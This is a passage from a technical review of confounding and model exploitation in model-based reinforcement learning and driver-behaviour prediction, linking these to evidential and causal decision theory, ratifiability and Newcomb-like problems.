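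The group tested five models that learn from images and three predictors that receive the task-relevant part of the simulator's true state, such as the positions of objects. With the true state, planning worked at least as well as before in tasks where the agent only moved through free space. It got consistently worse in tasks that involved touching objects, where prediction errors were often ten to a thousand times larger than on the original task. Confounding is unlikely to explain these failures, because a predictor that already has the relevant state can learn little more from the agent's choice of action. The image-based models generally did worse still, partly because they misread unfamiliar scenes.

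Nam and colleagues then held the state fixed, swapped in other actions, and measured how much the prediction changed. The prediction changed less in situations where the recorded agents had behaved most predictably, such as on the way to the block in Push-T. This supports their explanation, but they point out that a small change isn't necessarily an error.

A large change isn't necessarily correct either. *Does the Action Matter?* (Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo, 2026) reports a similar test on models that predict which parts of a street scene will be road, car, pedestrian and so on about half a second later. On recordings from German cities, giving the best model the car's real speed and turning rate raised its accuracy score by 2.5 points over a model without them. Giving it the speed and turning rate from a different recording lowered the score by 23.2 points. On a set of American dashcam videos,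 the gain was 0.6 points and the drop was 7.0.

These models clearly use the action. But the recordings only show what happened after the driver's actual action, so the prediction for a swapped action can't be checked against them. A confounded model would also react strongly to a swap, because it treats the action as evidence about the scene. Some swaps were also implausible, such as a high speed straight after a standstill, and Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo caution that these may account for part of the drop.

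### Planners that look for errors

A harmless gap in the data can lead a planner to a bad decision. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example in which an agent usually follows a route to a region where it earns 1 per step. The agent almost never enters another region, where every reward is negative, so errors there barely affect the training loss, and the model wrongly assigns a reward of 20 to part of it. The best plan in the model therefore goes straight there. Delgrange and colleagues call this the out-of-trajectory problem, because the plan leaves the trajectories on which the model was accurate.

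They call another of their examples a "confounding policy update". The agent's internal summary merges two states, a common one and a rare one that occurs with probability ε. One action earns 2 in the common state and loses 2/ε in the rare one. With ε = 0.1, always taking it would earn 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2 on average. If the agent tries the action on 1% of 1,000 visits, there is a 35% chance that all ten tries happen in the common state, and the action then appears to always earn 2.

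Despite the name, this error arises because losses are rare in the data, not because of a hidden cause. The agent acts on the merged summary, so its choice gives no information about which state it is in, and enough tries would yield the right average.

The remedy in *Deep SPI* is to change the policy only a little at a time. Let D be the largest factor by which the new policy raises the probability of any action, and γ the discount applied to later rewards. If D stays below 1/γ, the gap between the predicted and the real total reward is at most

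(average episode length) × (reward loss / γ + K × transition loss) / (1/D − γ)

where the losses measure the model's average errors under the old policy, and K depends on how smoothly the model's predictions vary. The condition is strict. With γ = 0.99, an action that the agent took 10% of the time may rise to just under 10.1% before it has to collect new data.

In a small maze built around two such states, the *Deep SPI* algorithm learned to distinguish them and scored about 8, compared with about 4.8 for PPO, a widely used method that learns without a world model. It also did better overall on 57 Atari games with added randomness. But a version that trained its policy inside the learned model had a lower median score than the comparison methods, so the experiments support the theory less well for this kind of training, which is the use that matters most here.

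In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) provide broader evidence that missing data and exploitation cause failures. They used DreamerV3, whose policy learns entirely inside its world model, on 31 tasks. One agent collected its own data. A second, called the tandem agent, received the same training data in the same order and differed only in its random starting weights. The tandem agent generally did worse, and its model made larger errors on the states it visited.

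The researchers attribute this to self-correction. When the first agent's model overrates a place, the agent goes there and records what happens. The tandem agent's model overrates different places, where neither agent collects data. In a simple maze, the typical state on the first agent's path appeared 650 times in the data, while the typical state on the tandem agent's path appeared 37 times.

Letting an offline agent collect about 10% of its data itself was enough to restore performance. Recordings of exploration also helped, but recordings of expert play alone made performance worse. In some tasks the tandem agent did badly even with an exact copy of the first agent's model, so not all of the loss came from differences in the world model.

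Confounding could also have contributed. The tandem agent learned from choices that the first agent based on its own latent state, which may have contained details missing from the tandem agent's. But confounding alone would not send an agent into states that are rare in the data.

More search doesn't solve the problem. When Kim's group had the planner compare 128 candidate actions instead of 16, the retargeted model's regret at 5% departures fell from 0.39 to 0.18, but the standard model's regret at 0.5% departures rose from 0.75 to 0.77. In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep a robot's planner close to the actions its usual policy proposes, which they say reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it. Their planner takes over when the usual policy stops making progress, and it raised success from 72.6% to 81.5% on a set of simulated tasks and from 40% to 60% on a real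 robot arm.

### Predicting other drivers

The clearest case of confounding outside games comes from self-driving cars. A planner must predict how other drivers will react to each path it might take. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) proposes a model that predicts another driver's path from the car's own future path. Such a model learns from recordings in which both cars had human drivers, or at least drivers who could see each other.

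*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) shows why this is dangerous. People pull out in front of another car when they see it slowing down, so in the recordings, pulling out is a sign that the other driver was yielding anyway. Suppose other drivers yield 30% of the time, and a driver pulls out in 95% of those cases and in 5% of the rest. Then the other driver was yielding in 0.285 / 0.32 = 89% of the recorded cases of pulling out. If a robot car pulled out regardless, only 30% of drivers would yield, plus any who braked in response.

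Tang and colleagues simulated two cars 15 meters from a crossing point, a human-driven car moving at 8 m/s and a robot car moving at 5 m/s. The robot's plan was to speed up sharply and go first. In a prediction conditioned on the whole plan, the human always yielded and the cars never collided. When the robot carried out the plan in the simulation, the human sometimes didn't yield, and otherwise braked much later than predicted.

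A model that uses a car's later path as a clue to the other driver's earlier behavior is dangerous, but it scores better on ordinary tests because the recorded drivers did react to each other. Tang's group therefore proposed a different check, which splits the robot's path into segments and measures how much the later segments improve predictions for the first few moments. The improvement should be close to zero, because other drivers can't react to something that hasn't happened yet. The group reports that Trajectron++, a published prediction model, failed this check on real traffic recordings.

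Later work deals with the same problem by predicting one step at a time. *Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models* (2023) prevents the car's actions after a given moment from affecting predictions up to that moment. *MotionLM* (2023) measures the difference on Waymo's recordings of interacting road users. Compared with predictions made without another road user's future path, giving the model the entire path raised an accuracy score by 8.2%, while revealing it only as it unfolded raised the score by 3.7%. More than half of the 8.2% gain therefore came from information that a planner can't use, because the path it is considering is not evidence of what other drivers are about to do.

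Predicting step by step doesn't remove confounding from every hidden cause. If both drivers brake for a siren that no sensor recorded, the model can wrongly learn that braking makes the other car brake.

The question doesn't arise for many current systems because they don't use the car's plan to make predictions. According to the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), benchmarks typically test predictions that don't depend on the plan. *INTERACT* (2026) adapts an existing step-by-step predictor to take the plan into account, and describes the benefit of general prediction models for interactive planning as still marginal.

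A paper with "confounding" in its title or abstract may not be about a hidden cause that influenced both the recorded action and its result. *CausalVAD* (2026), for example, uses the word for misleading correlations inside a driving network, such as recognizing a pedestrian by the stroller nearby.

### How much of this is confounding?

The evidence for missing data and exploitation is much stronger than the evidence for confounding. Kim's group directly varied how rare actions were, and Chen's group showed across many tasks that an agent does worse when it can't collect its own data. In *AnyGoal*, failures remained even when the models received the relevant state.

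The best evidence of confounding in large models is still about their predictions. The 3D maze experiment showed the bias in a network trained on images, and the results for Trajectron++ and *MotionLM* show that models of real traffic use a car's future path as evidence of what others were already doing. None of these experiments measured how much worse a real car or robot performed because of the bias. The chess experiment by Ozair and colleagues found worse play but didn't measure how much of it the bias caused.

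That gap is weak evidence that confounding is harmless, since most evaluations would miss it. To detect it, evaluators would have to make the agent carry out random plans regardless of what it sees, which is easy in a simulator but dangerous at a real road junction.

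## What does this show about agents that treat their own choices as evidence?

An uncorrected partial model treats a planned action as evidence of what the agent will have seen before taking it. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people should reason about their own decisions in a similar way. Evidential decision theory ranks each act by the outcome we should expect on learning that we will perform it, while causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would cause.

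Evidential and causal decision theory can disagree when something hidden influences both the act and the outcome. In an imaginary case called the smoking lesion, a lesion makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory seems to imply that people shouldn't smoke, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion, while causal decision theory implies that anyone who enjoys smoking should smoke, because abstaining wouldn't remove the lesion.

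Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write both theories as formulas. With y for the outcome and V(y) for its value to the agent, they are:

evidential: choose a to maximize Σ_y p(y | a) V(y)

causal: choose a to maximize Σ_y p(y | do(a)) V(y)

These formulas use the observational and interventional conditionals from the hospital example. If V(y) is the reward, a planner with an uncorrected model maximizes the first line, while a planner with a corrected model maximizes the second when it compares fixed actions. Rezende and colleagues present their method as causal statistics and don't take a side in the philosophical debate, so calling the uncorrected planner an evidential decision maker is an interpretation.

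### Is evidential reasoning to blame?

The bear games could be a counterexample to evidential decision theory, since an agent that ranks plans by an observational conditional leaves home for a forest that isn't worth visiting. But the mistake could also be in the probabilities, because they come from a log of an agent that looked at the bear before acting, and the planner applies them to an action that a search picked in advance.

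To separate these readings, let c stand for how the agent chose its action. In the forest where the agent is right 90% of the time,

E[reward | hug, c = looked at the bear] = 0.85

E[reward | hug, c = picked by search] = 0.25

Both averages are observational conditionals. The first is taken over the hugs in the log, and the second is what we would record if the agent carried out planned hugs regardless of what it met. Evidential decision theory requires the decision maker's own probabilities, given everything it knows, and a planner's designers know that its actions come from a search. An evidential planner that used this knowledge would value the hug at 0.25 and stay at home.

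We can also test the readings by changing the data but not the decision rule. If we retrain the uncorrected model on data from a blind policy, the planner stays at home, even though it still ranks plans by an observational conditional. In this game, therefore, the wrong probabilities account for the whole error.

This defense of evidential reasoning depends on causal assumptions, because the original log contains no actions picked by search. To get 0.25 from the log, we have to assume that the bear was there before the agent chose and that the search has no information about the bear. The log can't confirm these assumptions, since a forest where hugging every bear earns 0.85 could have produced the same records. An evidential planner therefore needs the same causal knowledge as a causal planner.

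Everitt and colleagues describe a similar dependence. They rewrite a model with a hidden state so that the same uncertainty appears as chance events, without changing the probabilities of any actions or observations. An evidential agent makes the same choices in both versions, but a causal agent may not. Someone has to decide which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state, and in 2015 Everitt and colleagues considered how to do this in general an open question.

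### The tickle defense

In the early 1980s, the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that evidential decision theory doesn't tell people to avoid smoking in the lesion case. The lesion influences a rational person's choice by changing what they want or believe. People can notice their own desires, and once they have taken the desire into account, their choice is no further evidence about the lesion. Philosophers call this the tickle defense, where the tickle is the noticeable urge to smoke.

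Everitt and colleagues replace the lesion with a parasite that attracts people to cats, because people already know that smoking causes cancer. We can use their version with invented numbers. Half of all people have the parasite. The urge to pet a kitten comes to 80% of those who have it and 20% of those who don't. Of the people with the urge, 90% pet the kitten, compared with 10% of those without it. Petting has a utility of 1, and having the parasite has a utility of -10.

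In the whole population, 74% of those who pet the kitten have the parasite, compared with 26% of those who don't. Petting therefore appears to be worth 1 − 7.4 = −6.4 and refraining −2.6. But among people with the urge, 80% have the parasite whether or not they pet the kitten, so petting is worth −7 and refraining −8. Among people without the urge, petting is worth −1 and refraining −2. Petting is therefore the better choice for anyone who takes the urge into account.

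The urge plays the same role as z in the corrected model. If u is the hidden cause, Eells needs p(u | urge, a) = p(u | urge), the same independence that Rezende's group needs for z. But Eells must assume that people know their own motives and that the hidden cause influences the choice only through the urge. Critics reply that a theory of decision should also guide people who lack this self-knowledge. An agent's designers can guarantee the independence without relying on introspection.

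The timing also differs. A person holding a kitten can already feel the urge, or notice its absence. A planner that hasn't entered the forest doesn't yet have the intention it will form on meeting the bear, so it has to predict the possible values of z and average over them.

### Deciding and performing

Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, proposed a different way out in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*. He distinguished deciding on an act from performing it. A decision d is ratifiable if, given that one has made it, no other act would be better to perform:

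E[V | decide d, perform d] ≥ E[V | decide d, perform a] for every act a

In the smoking lesion problem, deciding whether to smoke already gives the agent all the evidence about the lesion that acting on the decision would. Someone who has decided to abstain would therefore still prefer to smoke, because they would enjoy it, so only the decision to smoke is ratifiable.

The right-hand side describes someone who decides on one action and performs another. Jeffrey imagined this happening by a slip, but an agent that explores does it deliberately and records each case. Its intended action corresponds to the decision, and its executed action to the performance. As in Jeffrey's test, a planner with a corrected model finds the action with the highest expected reward after a given intention.

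An agent that is right about bears 90% of the time has ratifiable intentions, since the planner does best by following them. If the agent is right only 10% of the time, neither intention is ratifiable, and the planner reverses both. Everitt and colleagues' version of the coverage condition requires an agent's model to give every action some probability, because the agent can't condition on an action it considers impossible.

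Neither Eells nor Jeffrey was writing about training data, and Rezende and colleagues cite neither, so these parallels are also an interpretation. Under Jeffrey's test, people should reconsider a decision they can't ratify, whereas the planner leaves the intention as it is and acts against it.

### An intention as evidence about a hidden cause

An agent sometimes does better by treating its own inclination as evidence. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) studies bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payouts, such as slot machines. In the paper's version, an unrecorded factor influences both the player's choice and the payout.

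Suppose there are two machines, and players tend to be drawn to the one that is less likely to pay them. The numbers are invented:

| Machine the player is inclined to choose | Share of players | Chance that A pays | Chance that B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| B | 50% | 60% | 20% |

Players win 20% of the time on either machine when they follow their inclination, and 40% of the time on either machine when an experimenter assigns the machines by coin toss. In each set of records, the machines look equally good. The experiment is unbiased, but a NIPS reviewer of *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* points out that randomizing the decision loses information about the player's intention.

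Together, the two sets of records reveal a better strategy. Let x be machine A's chance of paying a player who is inclined to choose B. The experiment's 40% is an average over both kinds of player, so

0.40 = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × x

which gives x = 0.60. Players should notice which machine attracts them and play the other one. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that an agent facing hidden causes of this kind needs both experimental and observational data.

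This strategy maximizes the expected payout of an action among players with a given inclination, which corresponds to the corrected model's prediction for an action given the intended action z. An agent that logs its intention and then sometimes explores can measure this payout directly. If there were three machines, it would have to, because the equation for each machine would then have two unknowns.

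An agent's actual inclination can be evidence about its surroundings, unlike an action that a planner merely tries out, because those surroundings may have helped produce the inclination.

### Models that learn from their own past actions

*Shaking the foundations* describes a related mistake about actions the agent has already taken. It deals with sequence models, such as language models, which learn from records of experts and can then act by sampling what an expert would do next. If a model treats its own earlier actions as if an expert had chosen them, it draws false conclusions, which the report calls self-delusion. The report mentions that Rezende's group had made related points.

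In the simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include what the expert knew. Let θ be the box with the prize. When the expert opens box 1, the model can correctly infer that θ = 1.

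Now the model has to choose a box itself. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks each box with probability 0.5. Suppose it picks box 1 and updates on its own choice as it would on the expert's:

p(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

The model now assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, and it would have done the same if it had chosen box 2. The correct update leaves out the factor p(a | θ), the expert's probability of choosing a, because the model's choice did not depend on θ. This gives p(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = 0.5.

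Repeated choices make the error worse. *Shaking the foundations* also considers five slot machines, of which the best pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If a model treats its own choices as the expert's, each time it plays a machine it multiplies the odds that the machine is the best, relative to any other, by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. A loss should divide those odds by 3. Playing and losing therefore doubles them, so the model assigns a rising probability to a machine being the best even as it keeps losing on it.

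In one run, the model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, winning 5 and losing 14, although machine 1 was the best. The payouts alone favor machine 1 over machine 3 by about 20,000 to 1. If each play also counts as evidence for machine 3, by a factor of 6, the odds become about 31 billion to 1 in favor of machine 3. The model gets stuck because this factor outweighs the losses. Two of the three runs that made this mistake settled mainly on a wrong machine, while all three runs that treated past actions as interventions ended up playing mostly machine 1, though three runs of each kind are only an illustration.

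The factor p(a | θ) causes the same error here as the behavior policy's π(a | s) does in the forest. The planner applies it to actions it is only considering, so the agent can correct the error by looking at the bear and replanning. But the sequence model applies it to actions already taken, and every later prediction starts from the false conclusion. Only informative observations can outweigh that error. If the best machine paid 99% of the time and the others 1%, each loss would divide the odds that the chosen machine is the best by 99, and the factor of 6 would matter little.

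The same thing can happen in a conversation. If a language model makes up a menu item and then treats its own sentence as if a well-informed person had written it, the model counts the sentence as evidence that the item is on the menu.

The remedy also differs from the correction for planners. During training, the model samples an action and adds it to the history, and an expert who knows θ shows what they would have done at that point. The model learns to predict the expert's action without treating its own as evidence. This requires an expert who can respond during training. *Shaking the foundations* calls learning such a policy from recordings alone an open problem, because the recordings don't show what the expert would have done after the model's action.

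*Shaking the foundations* argues that reinforcement learning usually avoids self-delusion because its models take actions as inputs and assign them no probabilities. That isn't enough to protect a planner, because an uncorrected partial model also takes actions as inputs and can still mislead it.

### When a predictor reads the intention

In the forest, the agent's intention has no effect on which bear it meets. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969, the world responds to what someone is going to choose. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that one.

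Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that the million is inside. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't change what the opaque box contains. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4% of philosophers favored taking both boxes and 21.3% favored taking one.

Suppose that the player is an agent with a corrected model, and that the predictor reads z, the intended action, after the agent has formed it and before the agent acts. The payoffs are:

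| Intention, z | Take the opaque box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | 0 | 1,000 |

With some exploration, the model learns all four numbers correctly. In each row, taking both boxes earns 1,000 more than taking one, so the planner always recommends taking both. If the agent's old rule m always produces the intention to take one box, the model predicts 1,001,000 for a planning policy that then takes both. The real agent would earn that amount as long as it kept forming its intentions by m.

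But suppose the designers retrain the agent to intend what the planner recommends. The predictor now detects the intention to take both boxes and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets 1,000. An agent that intended to take one box and did would get 1,000,000. Retraining the model on the new data doesn't help, because taking both boxes is still better by 1,000 given either intention. In Jeffrey's terms, only the decision to take both boxes is ratifiable.

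The model's predictions were all correct. It predicts the effects of changing how the agent acts on its intentions, but the retraining changed m, the rule that forms those intentions.

The designers could train the agent to form the intention with the better row, and that would work here, but the same reasoning would fail in the forest. Intentions to hug go with high rewards there because the agent has seen a teddy, and forming the intention regardless of what it has seen would not change which kind of bear it faces.

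You can't tell from the log whether the opaque box's contents depend on the agent's intention. Suppose that instead of a predictor, an organizer fills the box only on sunny days, which are half of all days. The agent sees the weather and happens to intend to take one box when it is sunny and both when it isn't. Its log would match that of an agent that plays against the predictor and forms each intention half the time. Against the predictor, an agent that always intends to take one box and does so earns 1,000,000. With the sunny-day organizer, it averages 500,000, which is 1,000 less than it would get by always taking both.

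An uncorrected planner would recommend one box in either case. If the agent forms each intention half the time and departs from it 1% of the time, 99% of the agents that took one box had intended to. The uncorrected model therefore values taking one box at 990,000 and taking both at 11,000. These predictions are wrong for an agent that keeps forming intentions as before, which would average 500,000 by taking one box and 501,000 by taking both. But if the designers train the agent to intend the recommended action, it will earn nearly a million from the predictor. The evidential ranking happens to favor the better intention here, although the logged data did not justify relying on it.

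### Judging acts or whole policies

The agent with the retrained intentions loses money because the planner evaluates single acts while the predictor responds to the rule that produces them. Everitt and colleagues find two evidential answers to what an agent should evaluate when it makes many decisions in sequence. It can treat only its next action as evidence, or it can treat its whole policy as evidence about the kind of agent it is.

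The two versions disagree in a longer story about the parasite. The agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. An agent that treats its whole policy as evidence reasons that it would not pet the kitten, concludes that it probably has no parasite, and skips the doctor. An agent that treats only its next action as evidence goes to the doctor, but still refuses to pet the kitten if it meets one.

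Everitt and colleagues prove that the two versions give the same result for causal decision theory, since setting later actions provides no evidence about earlier events. This holds in their model because observations depend on the hidden state and the actions, but not directly on the rule that selects the actions. If the agent is choosing its rule for forming intentions, the predictor that reads z falls outside this model. A causal decision maker who could set that rule in advance would choose to intend to take one box, since the intention causes the predictor to fill the box.

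In a related example from their paper, the agent can sign a contract before the prediction. The contract costs $300,000 and obliges the agent to pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent signs, because the penalty makes taking one box the better choice and the predictor will foresee this. The causal agent ends up with $700,000, while an evidential agent takes one box without paying for a contract.

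Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how much the agent ends up with. By that standard, causal decision theory does badly in versions of Newcomb's problem and evidential decision theory does badly in the parasite cases, so they accept neither as the final answer. Many philosophers reject this standard and consider taking both boxes rational even though it leaves the agent poorer.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, show which side ordinary learning programs end up on. In their version of the problem, the predictor reads the policy itself, meaning the probability p that the agent will take one box. Taking one box earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5. The average reward of the whole policy is

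p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

which is highest when the agent always takes one box. But a program that learns a value for each action finds that both boxes are always better by 5. It shifts toward taking both, and its reward falls from a possible 10 to 5.

Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If such a program explores enough to learn accurate values, increasingly picks the action with the highest value and settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable. They treat the policy as the decision and the action drawn from it as the act. The theorem covers programs that learn action values without a world model, so it doesn't apply directly to a planner with a corrected model. In the example with z, however, repeated retraining of the planner also led to a ratifiable policy.

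A ratifiable policy can also be the best one. In another of their examples, the agent chooses between two cities, and Death predicts the agent's policy and waits in the city where it expects to find the agent. The agent's best policy is to choose each city with equal probability, and this is also the only ratifiable policy.

Self-driving cars could face a practical version of the problem. Bell and colleagues imagine an experiment in which a car drives carefully or aggressively on randomly chosen days, and other drivers don't know which. If careful days have far fewer accidents and only slightly longer trips, the experiment supports careful driving. But once many careful cars are on the road, other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and start cutting them off. The experiment correctly measured the effect of a careful day, but not the effect of being known as a careful car. Carrying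 out random plans exposes confounding, but it would not reveal this second effect.

One response is to learn a value for each policy instead of each action. Bell and colleagues mention that this avoids their problem in principle, but they don't know how practical it is. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and implements an agent for small bandit and Newcomb-like problems.

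When there are only a few rules to compare, a simpler option for the designers of a corrected model is to have the agent follow each rule for a while and measure its average reward. Rezende and colleagues recommend collecting new data whenever the model can't evaluate the policy in question. If the agent always intends to take one box and then takes it, its average reward will be close to 1,000,000 with the predictor and close to 500,000 with the sunny-day organizer.
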